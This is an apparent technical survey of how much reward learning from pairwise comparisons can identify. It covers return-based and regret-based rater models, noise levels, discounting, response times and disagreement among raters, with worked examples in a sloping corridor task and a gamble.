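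In principle, segments of two moves are enough to determine γ in this task. The reward for the climb is 2 lower than for any other move. If the climb comes first in the segment, it lowers the return by 2, and the rater prefers standing still twice 88% of the time. If it comes second, it lowers the return by only 1.8, and the rate is 86%. The discount factor γ is the ratio of 1.8 to 2. However, a learner would need many answers to distinguish 88% from 86%, so γ may remain uncertain in practice.

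The table shows the results for the sloping corridor. The learner knows β in every row and γ in every row but the last. The true reward is −3 for climbing and −1 for leaving, stepping back or standing still.

| Segments the rater compares | What stays open | Another reward function that fits, in the same order | Best action in the far cell under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any length, including empty | Nothing | None | Climb |
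| Whole trajectories from the far cell | Potential shaping | −1, −10, 7, 0 | Climb |
| Two moves, neither after the exit | Constant shift | 1, 1, −1, 1 | Stand still |
| One move | Constant shift and discount factor | −1, −1, −3, −1, with γ = 0.5 | Stand still |

### Groups that no comparison links

The last row of the table assumes that the rater compares every move with every other. Suppose the rater compares only moves that start in the same cell. The answers then show that leaving and stepping back are equally good, and that the climb is 2 worse than standing still. But they don't show how moves in one cell compare with moves in the other. We can add 2 to the rewards of both moves in the far cell alone without changing any answer. Standing still then earns +1 per step, and the agent never leaves.

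The comparisons form a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that the rater compares. If a path of lines connects two items, adding the differences along the path gives the difference between them. If no path exists, the difference is unknown. Fang and colleagues therefore require the graph to be connected for Bradley–Terry scores to be identified up to one constant. When the items fall into several unconnected groups, each group has its own constant. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. The data then can't show whether a given poem is better than a given program.

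Segments can link groups in ways that unrelated items can't, because different segments can share moves. In the sloping corridor, two-move segments from the far cell can include moves from the near cell. Even if the rater only compares two-move segments that start in the same cell, the answers determine the rewards up to a single constant.

With finite data, connectedness does not guarantee that the best-fitting scores are finite. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 result that they are finite only if, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. An item that wins every comparison, for example, gets an infinite score.

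Loops of comparisons can be used to test the model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that scores can reproduce the choice rates exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. The 88% predicted earlier for three items follows from this rule, with log-odds of 1, 1 and −2 around the loop. A dataset without loops always passes, so it offers no evidence that the rater follows the model. Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and found sums too far from zero for sampling noise to explain.

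### The noise level and the unit of reward

The answers determine only the product of β and the rewards, as in the three-item example. If the learner doesn't know β, the rewards in every row of the table are therefore also undetermined up to a positive scale factor.

Scaling alone preserves the ranking of all policies, so Knox and colleagues usually set β to 1. But they note that the size of the rewards can matter when the training objective contains other terms, because it changes the balance between the rewards and those terms.

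Scaling can also cause harm when the zero point is open. Suppose the rater compares single moves in the sloping corridor, and the designer fixes the zero point by setting the reward for standing still to its true value of −1. The rater prefers the climb to standing still 12% of the time. With β = 1, this means the reward for the climb is 2 lower, at −3. If the designer wrongly assumes that β is 0.2, they will infer from the same answers that it is 10 lower, at −11. Walking out then appears to have a return of −11.9, which is worse than the −10 for standing still. Fixing the zero point from outside information is therefore safe only if the unit is also right.

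All of this assumes that β is the same for every pair. Xing considers raters with limited attention, for whom β is high when a difference is easy to notice and low when it is hidden. A choice rate of 60% could then mean a gap of 0.4 that the rater saw clearly (β = 1) or a gap of 4 that the rater barely noticed (β = 0.1). If β can vary freely from pair to pair, any scores that put each compared pair in the right order fit the data, so the error rates no longer indicate the size of the gaps. If raters can also favour an option for reasons unrelated to its reward, such as the order of presentation, any scores at all will fit.

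These results allow β to vary without limit, which is a worst case. Other signals, such as response time, may narrow the possibilities. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, ranking comparisons by response time raised the correlation between true and learned gaps from 0.53 to 0.68. But they programmed the simulated raters to answer faster when the gap was large, so the result shows what response time could add if people behave the same way.

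### How the two sets of results fit together

The first two rows of the table follow the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, and the last two follow the counterexamples of Knox and colleagues. The rater is the same in every row, and only the permitted comparisons and what the learner knows about γ differ.

If the rater in Knox and colleagues' analysis can compare segments of any length, the return model passes their test. Comparing single moves with the empty segment gives the reward of every possible move, up to scale if β is unknown. Comparing one-move segments with two-move segments then gives the discount factor, unless every move that can follow another has a reward of zero, in which case the discount factor doesn't matter.

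The original test treats each segment length separately, so the return model fails it if comparisons of single moves don't determine γ, even when comparisons of two-move segments would. Theorem 3.8 instead pools comparisons of all lengths, so longer segments can provide information that shorter ones lack.

The gap between the two results is small for someone collecting data. In the sloping corridor, two-move comparisons leave one number unknown, the shift c, and one more pair is enough to find it. The return of leaving and then doing nothing exceeds the return of standing still twice by 0.9 − 0.9c, so the rater's choice rate for that pair determines c.

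## How much depends on the form of the rater's errors?

The rater in the previous section made errors at a known rate, and those errors provided most of the information. A rater who always picks the higher return shows which of two returns is higher but not by how much. Economists call this ordinal information, because any increasing transformation of the returns fits the choices equally well. Cardinal information also determines the relative sizes of the gaps between returns, leaving only the zero point and the unit undetermined.

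*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) describes economists' reluctance to draw cardinal conclusions from choices. Roy Allen, for example, wrote in 1935 that the intensity of a preference "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice". We can infer intensity from choices between lotteries or from the rater's errors, but each method requires an assumption about the rater.

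### A gamble that perfect answers cannot settle

Knox and colleagues give an example in which the sizes of the gaps between returns matter. An agent can play safe and earn 0, or take a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. A loss earns −10. If a win earns 11, the gamble has an expected return of 0.5 and the agent should take it. If a win earns 9, the expected return is −0.5 and the agent should play safe. Every outcome ends the episode, so the rater has only three outcomes to compare. A noiseless rater who judges by return prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss in both cases, so the rater's answers can't be used to determine which action is best.

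A Boltzmann rater's errors would distinguish the two cases. With β = 0.1, the rater picks the win over the safe outcome 75% of the time if the win earns 11 and 71% of the time if it earns 9. About a thousand answers are enough to tell these rates apart. With β = 1, the rater picks the safe outcome by mistake about once in 60,000 answers if the win earns 11 and once in 8,100 if it earns 9. Only a dataset larger than any real one would reveal that difference. A perfect rater's answers never reveal the size of the win. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) notes the same limit for a general class of choice models. Differences in a utility set the choice probabilities in these models, but that utility becomes immaterial once every ranking is deterministic.

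### What the order of returns determines

Theorem 3.10 of Skalse and colleagues covers a noiseless rater who compares possible segments of every length. The ambiguity depends on the task, so the theorem gives bounds:

- In every task, the answers stay the same if we multiply all rewards by the same positive number or change the rewards of impossible moves.
- Apart from changes to impossible moves, only zero-preserving monotonic transformations can leave the answers the same. Comparing two single moves shows which earns more, and comparing a move with the empty segment shows whether its reward is positive, negative or zero.

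Some tasks reach each bound. The gamble has the largest ambiguity the theorem allows, since the win could have any positive reward and the loss any negative reward.

Theorem 3.11 covers noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories. The answers stay the same under k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable moves. Shaping and the mask carry over from the Boltzmann case, because the choice rates there determine the order of the trajectories. The theorem doesn't exclude further ambiguity, and the gamble has some. With the safe outcome at 0 and the loss at −10, wins of 11 and 9 give the same order, but none of these changes turns 11 into 9 while keeping the other two values fixed.

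If the outcome of every action is certain, the order of whole trajectories is enough to find the best behaviour, because the agent can follow the highest-ranked trajectory from its starting state. If outcomes are random, the agent chooses between probability distributions over trajectories, and the order of the trajectories doesn't determine which distribution has the highest mean reward. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but that noiseless comparisons are an exception.

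### Short segments without chance

In Knox and colleagues' other counterexample, which involves no chance, the segments are too short to show everything the agent must choose between. Suppose an agent can end the episode at once by a shortcut that earns −2, or walk to the end in two ordinary moves. If each ordinary move earns −0.5, walking has a return of −1 and is better. If each earns −1.5, walking has a return of −3 and the shortcut is better. In both cases, a noiseless rater who compares single moves prefers an ordinary move to the shortcut and is indifferent between ordinary moves.

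Longer segments don't remove the problem if the walk is longer too. With two-move segments and a three-move walk, ordinary moves could each earn −0.6 or −0.8. Two moves then return −1.2 or −1.6, both better than −2. Three moves return −1.8, which is better than −2, or −2.4, which is worse, so the best action changes. For any fixed segment length, Knox and colleagues can build a task in which the walk is one move longer than the segments the rater sees.

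With a Boltzmann rater, we could tell the two versions of the shorter task apart even from comparisons of single moves. With β = 1, the rater picks an ordinary move over the shortcut 82% of the time in one version and 62% in the other.

### Comparing lotteries

In the gamble, the learner could ask the rater about the same choice the agent faces. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A rater who judges lotteries by expected return prefers an even chance of winning or losing to the safe outcome if the win earns 11, but not if it earns 9. The learner can measure the value of the win exactly by varying the odds until the rater is indifferent. This happens when the chance of winning is 10/21 (47.6%) if the win earns 11, or 10/19 (52.6%) if it earns 9.

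John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences over lotteries which satisfy certain axioms determine a utility function up to its zero point and unit. Theorem 3.12 of Skalse and colleagues applies this result to whole trajectories, with the return as the utility. Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over trajectories determine the reward up to k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable moves. The shaping corresponds to the free zero point, since it changes every trajectory's return by the same amount, and the scaling corresponds to the free unit. A Boltzmann rater who compares whole trajectories leaves exactly the same ambiguity when β is unknown, so the rater's errors provide the same cardinal information here as lotteries do.

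Baccelli and Mongin point out, however, that the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique only among functions whose expected value represents the preferences. The ranking of lotteries doesn't by itself show that the rater averages returns. Suppose the win earns 11, but the rater dislikes risk and rejects the even gamble. A learner that assumes the rater judges by expected return will conclude that the win earns less than 10.

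### Long segments in place of lotteries

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that long segments can replace lotteries, because a long segment can contain different outcomes in any proportion and the proportions can serve as probabilities. Their result is for the bootstrapped-return model, which includes the return model as the special case where the rater expects nothing after the segment ends. It holds without Boltzmann noise as long as the rater picks the better segment more than half the time, because repeated answers then reveal the order.

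Suppose the gambling agent returns to the start after every outcome, and ignore discounting. A win followed by a loss has a return of 1 if the win earns 11 and −1 if it earns 9, while two safe moves have a return of 0. A noiseless rater's choice between these segments therefore shows whether the gamble is worth taking. Segments with other proportions of wins and losses can be used to determine the size of the win more precisely. For example, if the win earns 11, the rater is indifferent between 21 safe moves and a segment with ten wins and eleven losses, which shows that the win is exactly 1.1 times the size of the loss.

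This works in general if the agent can make every move as often as it likes, in any combination. Each answer then gives the sign of

n₁R₁ + n₂R₂ + n₃R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards for the different moves, and each n is how many more times that move occurs in one segment than in the other. If two reward functions are not positive multiples of each other, we can find whole numbers that make the sum positive under one and zero or negative under the other. The rater's answer for such a pair rules one of them out. The answers therefore determine the rewards up to a positive scale factor. If the segments must have equal lengths, the numbers n must add up to zero, and the constant shift also stays open.

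Absorbing states, which the agent can never leave, can prevent this. In the original gamble every outcome is absorbing, so no segment contains both a win and a loss. A move that ends the episode can occur at most once in a segment, which limits how precisely the learner can infer its reward from the rater's answers. Suppose an agent can leave a building by a door for a reward of −2.4, and every other move earns −1. The rater prefers two ordinary moves to the door and the door to three ordinary moves, so the door's reward is between −3 and −2. No other comparison narrows the range, because every other move changes the return by a whole number. If a lift also leads out and takes two or three moves with equal probability, its expected return is −2.5, and the learner can't tell whether the door is better.

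Marklund and Van Roy's assumptions exclude the original gamble. In the future that their rater imagines, the long-run frequency of each state must not depend on the starting state, but it does if a win and a loss each last forever. However, they define a segment as any sequence of states and actions, even one that the environment could never produce, so a rater could judge a hypothetical win followed by a loss. It is an empirical question whether people can give meaningful answers about such sequences or weigh ten wins against eleven losses.

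### One unknown error curve

Errors can also reveal the sizes of gaps when the learner doesn't know their exact form. Suppose that the rater chooses A over B with probability

F(score of A − score of B),

where F is some increasing curve that is the same for every pair. Economists call such a rater Fechnerian, after the psychologist Gustav Fechner. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) adds the condition F(x) = 1 − F(−x), which makes the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B sum to one. The logistic function is one such curve and the normal cumulative distribution function is another.

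Because F is increasing, a higher choice rate means a larger reward gap, so the learner can tell whether to take the even gamble without knowing that the curve is logistic. The gamble is worth taking exactly when the win exceeds the safe outcome by more than the safe outcome exceeds the loss, so the learner only has to compare two choice rates. With β = 0.1, a Boltzmann rater picks the safe outcome over the loss 73% of the time. It picks the win over the safe outcome 75% of the time if the win earns 11 and 71% of the time if the win earns 9.

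When the odds are uneven, knowing the order of the gaps between three outcomes isn't enough. If the chance of winning is 0.3, the win's margin over the safe outcome must be more than 7/3 times the loss's shortfall for the gamble to be worth taking, and the ordering can't show that. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gerard Debreu gave conditions under which a learner can recover the whole scale from choice rates. For any four items, A must beat B at most as often as C beats D exactly when A beats C at most as often as B beats D. There must also be enough items to leave no gaps in the scale. The learner can then look for an item M such that A beats M exactly as often as M beats B, which puts M halfway between them. Repeated halving gives a scale with equal steps, and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary.

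A task with only a few outcomes has no such halfway items, so the learner may have to guess the curve, and a wrong guess can change which action looks best. Suppose a win earns 4, a loss earns −2 and the chance of winning is 0.35. The gamble has an expected return of 0.1, slightly better than a safe outcome of 0. The rater has Boltzmann noise with β = 1 but answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. The rater picks the win over the safe outcome 93% of the time and the safe outcome over the loss 84% of the time. A learner who ignores the random answers infers rewards of 2.65 and −1.68, which give the gamble an expected return of −0.16. Comparing the win directly with the loss would reveal the mistake, because the learner would expect the rater to pick the win 99% of the time, but the actual rate is 95%.

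### Errors that differ from pair to pair

The ordering of gaps no longer holds if each pair has its own error curve, as in Xing's analysis of raters with limited attention.

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) ask what a learner can infer from choices when it knows almost nothing about the rater's errors. In their model, the rater perceives the true gap between two items' scores plus an error that averages zero, and picks whichever item seems better. Without further assumptions, the learner can't tell from the choice rates even which item has the higher score. If the rater picks one item 60% of the time, the perceived gap favours that item 60% of the time, but its average, which is the true gap, could still favour the other.

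Their example is a choice between a certain payment of 1 and a ticket that pays 20 with probability 1/20. The person's attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next, and they take the certain payment 60% of the time. They favour the payment by at most 0.83 units of utility, but can favour the ticket by as much as 2.31. On average, the ticket is better by about 0.05, so an analyst who assumes symmetric errors would wrongly conclude that the payment is better.

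Response times can help, because people tend to answer faster when the options are further apart. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that response time depends only on the size of the perceived gap and falls as the gap grows. They prove that x scores at least as high as y if, for every time limit t, the rater chooses x within t at least as often as they choose y within t. The choices made within t are those where the perceived gap exceeds some threshold, so the condition means that, for every threshold, gaps above it favour x at least as often as they favour y. The average gap therefore can't favour y.

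The condition is sufficient, but it doesn't always hold. In the ticket example, the person chooses the certain payment more often overall, but their fastest choices, about a fifth of the total, are all for the ticket. Neither option leads at every time limit, so the response times don't reveal which one the person prefers. They do show that the errors are asymmetric, because data from any model with symmetric errors satisfy the condition for the better option. So do data from the standard drift-diffusion models in psychology, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold.

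With symmetric errors, response times can also order two items that the rater never compared. Suppose the rater picks z over x 80% of the time. The perceived gap is then below zero in 20% of trials and, by symmetry, above twice the true gap in another 20%. Because larger perceived gaps produce faster choices, this second group is the fastest quarter of the choices of z over x, and the cutoff time for that quarter corresponds to a perceived gap of exactly twice the true one. If the rater picks z over y 60% of the time, the corresponding cutoff is for the fastest two thirds (40/60) of the choices of z over y. If the cutoffs are three seconds for x and two seconds for y, then z exceeds x by less than it exceeds y, so x is better than y. Someone who assumed the same error curve for both comparisons would conclude the opposite from the choice rates alone.

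| What the learner assumes about errors | What choice rates reveal | What response times can add |
|---|---|---|
| They average zero | Nothing | Which of two compared items scores higher |
| They are also symmetric | Which of two compared items scores higher | The order of some items the rater never compared |
| They also have the same distribution for every pair | The order of the gaps | Exact choice rates for some pairs the rater never saw |

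Real response times also depend on how quickly a person reads and how complex the task is. The ResponseRank method of Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compares times only within groups, such as the answers of one rater. It sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the scores so that faster answers have larger gaps between the two options. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley–Terry training to reach the same accuracy. Its tests on language models and control tasks used agreement between annotators and simulated returns instead of response times, so the gain from timing people is less certain than these percentages suggest.

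### Raters who disagree

Most datasets pool the answers of many people. Even if each person has Boltzmann noise with the same β, the pooled answers may not match those of any single Boltzmann rater. Suppose half the raters give X, Y and Z scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. With β = 1, the pooled answers favor X over Y and Y over Z 69% of the time each. A single Boltzmann rater with those rates would pick X over Z 83% of the time, but the pooled answers favor X over Z only 74% of the time.

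*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the rater's identity as hidden context, which is anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the learned reward function. In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave out Pell Grants, which helps most users slightly and harms a minority badly.

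For example, suppose 80% of users lose 1 from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, users choose the reply with the information only 42% of the time overall, so the learner gives it the lower score. If the minority gained 100 instead of 10, the rate would still be 42%, because those users already choose that reply almost every time.

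Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair is equally common, Bradley–Terry training ranks items by their Borda count, which is an item's average win rate against the others. This is because the best-fitting scores reproduce each item's average win rate, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the scores finite, and a higher score always means a higher fitted win rate. The ranking of two items can therefore depend on what else is in the dataset. For example, suppose raters make no errors, and 60% of them rank three items A, B, C while 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70% and it gets the higher score. If C were removed from the dataset, A would get the higher score.

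If the hidden context adds the same kind of independent variation to every item's score, the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average score. But in general, no method is guaranteed to recover that ranking from the comparisons, even with unlimited data. The proof assumes that each rater answers without error given their own context, so each answer shows the direction of a preference but not its strength.

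As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues learn a distribution of scores for each item instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters judged chatbot replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. The drop was a correct sign that the combined data mixed two standards. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Another version of the method, which scored each reply by the low end of its distribution, reduced this to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

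Some disagreements between raters don't show up in pooled choice rates. Suppose half the raters have one set of scores and the other half have the same scores with the signs reversed. Every item then beats every other 50% of the time, as if all the raters were indifferent. Adding more items or answers doesn't help, and neither does fitting a distribution to each item, because every rate is still 50%.

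Asking the same person twice does help distinguish two groups with opposite preferences from indifferent raters. If one group scores the first option in a pair 2 points above the second, the other group scores it 2 points below, and β = 1, a rater from either group gives the same answer both times in 79% of cases, compared with 50% for an indifferent rater. This evidence is available only if the dataset records who gave each answer.

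## What do comparisons based on regret reveal?

When a rater judges by regret, their answers depend on what the agent could have done instead and on what can still happen after the segment ends. Even a very short segment therefore carries information about the optimal policy. However, both the rater and the learner need more information about the task.

### Regret with and without chance

When the outcome of every action is certain, Knox and colleagues define the regret of a segment as

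V*(first state) − [return within the segment + V*(last state)].

The first term is the most reward the agent could have earned from where it started. The bracketed term is the reward it did earn plus the most it can still earn.

In their grid example, as in the corridor comparison in the first section, both segments have a return of −2, but one has a regret of 0 and the other a regret of 4. If both start six steps from the goal, the formula gives −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0 for the segment that moves two steps closer and −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4 for the segment that moves two steps further away.

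In another of their examples, one clip ends with a car speeding towards a wall, and the other ends with a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so a rater who compares returns would prefer the first car. A rater who compares regret would prefer the second, because regret also depends on each car's state at the end of the clip.

The two scores agree when both segments start in the same state and end in terminal states. V* of the first state is then the same for both, V* of the last state is zero, and only the returns can differ.

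If outcomes are random, this formula mixes the quality of a decision with luck. In the gamble from the previous section, the agent can play safe for 0 or accept an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. Gambling is optimal, and V* is 0.5 at the start. Under the formula, regret is 0.5 − 11 = −10.5 after a win and 0.5 − (−10) = 10.5 after a loss, although the decision was the same.

The effect of luck on one move is the reward and future value that followed, minus what the agent could expect:

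[R(s,a,s') + V*(s')] − Q*(s,a)

Knox and colleagues add this amount to the regret of each move. The actual outcome cancels, which leaves V*(s) − Q*(s,a), or −A*(s,a). The regret of a segment is then the sum of these terms. With discounting, a mistake t moves into the segment counts γᵗ times as much:

regret = −[A*(s₀,a₀) + γA*(s₁,a₁) + γ²A*(s₂,a₂) + …]

| Outcome | Return | Regret by the first formula | Regret with luck removed |
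|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 11 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Safe | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | −10 | 10.5 | 0 |

With luck removed, a segment has zero regret if every decision in it was optimal and positive regret otherwise.

### Why the answers determine the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues prove that regret comparisons determine the optimal policies. Their proof assumes only that the rater picks the segment with less regret more than half the time, and picks each segment equally often when the regrets are equal. These assumptions hold for noiseless raters and for raters with Boltzmann noise.

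1. The true reward function and discount factor reproduce the rater's choice probabilities exactly. Every best-fitting combination must therefore reproduce them too.
2. The choice probabilities reveal the order of all segments by regret.
3. Regret is never negative, and the agent can achieve zero regret from any state by acting optimally. The segments with the least regret are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
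4. An action is optimal in a state exactly when some optimal segment contains it in that state. The segments with the least regret therefore determine the optimal actions.
5. A policy is optimal exactly when it uses only optimal actions. Every best-fitting combination therefore has the same optimal policies as the true one.

The third step fails when segments are compared by return, because the segment with the highest return may contain a bad decision that turned out well, or may end just before a mistake lowers the agent's reward.

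In the gamble, a noiseless regret rater is indifferent between a win and a loss and prefers both to the safe outcome. If a win earns 9 instead of 11, gambling is the mistake, and the rater prefers the safe outcome to both. These answers show whether to gamble, which a noiseless return rater's answers can't. A rater who uses the first formula, which includes luck, ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss whether a win earns 11 or 9, so those answers don't show whether to gamble either.

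Regret comparisons also reveal a constant shift in the rewards whenever the shift changes the optimal policy. The table shows the effect of adding 2 to every reward in the sloping corridor, with γ = 0.9.

| Move | Reward | Optimal advantage | Reward plus 2 | New optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near cell: leave | −1 | 0 | 1 | −9 |
| Near cell: step back | −1 | −3.51 | 1 | 0 |
| Far cell: climb | −3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
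| Far cell: stand still | −1 | −0.61 | 1 | 0 |

A rater who judges by return is indifferent between leaving and stepping back, both before and after the shift. A rater who judges by regret, with β = 1, picks leaving 97% of the time before the shift and about once in 8,100 comparisons after it.

The discount factor affects the answers in the same way, even when the rater compares single moves. With the original rewards, a regret rater picks the climb over standing still 65% of the time if γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.5, standing still is the better move, and the rater picks the climb 18% of the time.

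### How much more the error rates reveal

The theorem covers only the optimal policies. Comparisons with Boltzmann noise and a known β reveal much more. This follows from combining the regret model with a result from Skalse and colleagues, though it appears in neither paper.

1. The logarithm of the odds, divided by β, gives the exact difference in regret between any two segments. This determines every segment's regret up to a common constant.
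2. The lowest regret is zero, which fixes the constant.
3. Consider all the segments that begin with action a in state s. The lowest regret among them belongs to those with no later mistakes, and it equals −A*(s,a). The answers therefore determine every optimal advantage, whatever the segment length.
4. Skalse and colleagues prove that A* determines the reward function up to potential shaping and successor redistribution.

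To see why the last step holds, suppose two reward functions have the same A*. Let Φ(s) be V*(s) under the first minus V*(s) under the second. Shaping the first reward function with Φ lowers its Q* by Φ(s), so its Q* now equals the second's. By the Bellman equation, the shaped function and the second then have the same expected reward for every state and action, so they can differ only by successor redistribution.

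Skalse and colleagues use this fact to study demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s,a)). If the agent takes action a twice as often as action b in some state, a regret rater with the same β picks a over b twice as often as b over a. The agent's demonstrations and the rater's comparisons therefore reveal the same thing about the reward.

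The rater therefore never needs to compare moves from different states. In the sloping corridor, suppose the rater compares climbing only with standing still, and leaving only with stepping back. The choice rates of 65% and 97% give gaps in advantage of 0.61 and 3.51. The better move in each cell must have an advantage of zero, so these two comparisons determine all four advantages. With a return rater, the same two comparisons would not show whether the agent should ever leave.

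If β is unknown, the answers determine the optimal advantages up to a positive scale factor. This is exactly the information needed to rank all policies, which follows from Skalse and Abate's result on policy rankings. Even an agent that optimises imperfectly can therefore use it.

Noiseless regret comparisons determine less about the reward function. If a noiseless rater compares single moves in the sloping corridor, the learner learns that stepping back is a worse mistake than standing still, but not how much worse. So it can't tell whether an agent that occasionally steps back is better than one that always stands still.

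### Reward functions that give the same answers

We can use the optimal advantages as a reward function. In the sloping corridor, leaving and climbing would earn 0, stepping back would earn −3.51, and standing still would earn −0.61. No move earns more than zero, and the agent can always choose one that earns zero, so V* is zero everywhere and the optimal advantage of each move equals its reward. The new reward function therefore has the same optimal advantages as the original, and a regret rater would answer every comparison the same way under either reward function.

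This is an extreme case of potential shaping, with Φ = V*, followed by successor redistribution if outcomes are random. Comparisons of single moves can't determine γ. When the rewards are the advantages, V* is zero for every γ, so any discount factor fits the answers. The regret model still passes Knox and colleagues' test because all these combinations of reward and γ have the same optimal policies. Longer segments can reveal γ, since the rater gives less weight to a mistake that comes later.

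Comparisons based on regret don't determine the reward of each outcome, because successor redistribution can change those rewards without changing the comparisons. In the gamble, a regret rater's error rate shows that gambling is worth 0.5 more than playing safe, but this is consistent with a win of 11 and a loss of 10, or a win of 111 and a loss of 110. Comparisons from a return rater with Boltzmann noise would reveal the reward of each outcome relative to the safe one.

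Regret comparisons thus reveal less about the reward function than return comparisons of segments of any length, but the ambiguity they leave is harmless in the environment where the rater judges. In the sloping corridor, regret comparisons of single moves leave exactly the same ambiguity as return comparisons of whole trajectories, namely the potentials of the two cells.

### What the rater and the learner must know

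The theorem assumes that the rater can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues compare this to a common assumption in imitation learning, that people can demonstrate a task optimally or nearly so. They expect the theorem's assumption to hold less well where the rater has little expertise. If the rater has mistaken beliefs about the task, regret comparisons reveal which decisions the rater believes are good.

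The rater must also prefer a good decision that turned out badly to a bad one that turned out well. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. For raters who judge outcomes, the researchers suggest the first formula, which includes the effect of luck in the score but still counts the values of the first and last states.

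To infer a reward function from comparisons based on regret, the learner needs to know how the environment behaves. A segment's return under a candidate reward function is a simple sum, but its regret depends on V* and Q*, so the learner must find the optimal policy for each candidate before comparing that candidate with the rater's answers. If the learner fits the advantages directly, it can identify the best action without knowing the transition probabilities. But to recover a reward from those advantages, such as one that depends only on the state, it needs the probabilities to calculate and subtract the expected value of what follows each action.

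Knox and colleagues prepare a set of policies in advance so that they don't have to solve the task again for every candidate reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as coins collected or roadblocks hit. For each policy, they calculate the expected amount of each feature it will collect from every state. The policy's value under any candidate reward is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and a smoothed maximum of the values across the policies approximates V* and Q*. The approximation is good only if the set contains a policy close to the optimal one. The method is also slower than learning from returns, and the error it minimises was unstable during training, so the researchers kept the reward function from the best point of each run.

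### The test on 100 simulated tasks

Knox and colleagues tested whether regret comparisons are also more informative when data are limited. They generated 100 grid worlds in which a van must reach a destination and avoid sheep. Coins, roadblocks and road surfaces carried smaller rewards or penalties. The outcome of every action was certain. Each segment began in a random state and contained three random actions.

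For each task, one simulated rater judged pairs of segments by return and another judged the same pairs by regret. A learner that assumed the correct model of the rater then fitted a reward function to each set of answers. The researchers computed an optimal policy for each learned reward and measured its return under the true reward, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1. They counted any score above 0.9 as near-optimal.

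The regret model reached near-optimal performance in more tasks at every dataset size, both with Boltzmann noise and without errors. In 86% of the comparisons, the difference in returns was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Each learner knew which score its rater used, and the regret learner also had the prepared policies. The experiment therefore measures how informative the answers would be if people judged by regret, but doesn't test whether they do. Knox and colleagues suggest that regret may need fewer answers because it makes better use of the rater's errors and consistent preferences. They also consider it an advantage that regret doesn't depend on errors to reveal the optimal policy, and call dependence on errors of exactly the Boltzmann form "an undesirable crutch".

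### Learning a policy without a reward

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the search for optimal policies during training by making the policy itself the thing they fit. They work in a maximum-entropy setting, where the agent receives a bonus for acting unpredictably as well as its ordinary reward. A number α sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy π* then gives every action some probability, and

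A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s).

We can therefore replace each advantage in the regret score by the logarithm of a probability. The score of a segment becomes

α[log π(a₀|s₀) + γ log π(a₁|s₁) + γ² log π(a₂|s₂) + …],

and the learner adjusts π until the differences between scores account for the rater's answers. It needs no reward function, no value function and no model of the environment.

For example, suppose α = β = 1 and the optimal policy turns left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time in some state. Left then scores higher than right by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so the rater picks left over right 80% of the time, the same rate at which the policy turns left.

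A constant shift can be detected here, because adding a constant to every score would mean that the action probabilities in each state no longer sum to one. The requirement that they sum to one replaces the condition that the best action has an advantage of zero.

Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons recover π*. For segments of several moves, they take segments that differ only in their last action and add up the exponentials of their scores. The last move drops out because the action probabilities sum to one, and repeating this step reduces the problem to single moves. The cancellation works only without discounting, since the exponential of a discounted log-probability is no longer a probability. The result still holds with discounting, because the sliding argument used earlier for returns of equal-length segments shows that two sets of scores that fit the same answers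 can differ only by a constant, and that constant must be zero for the probabilities to sum to one.

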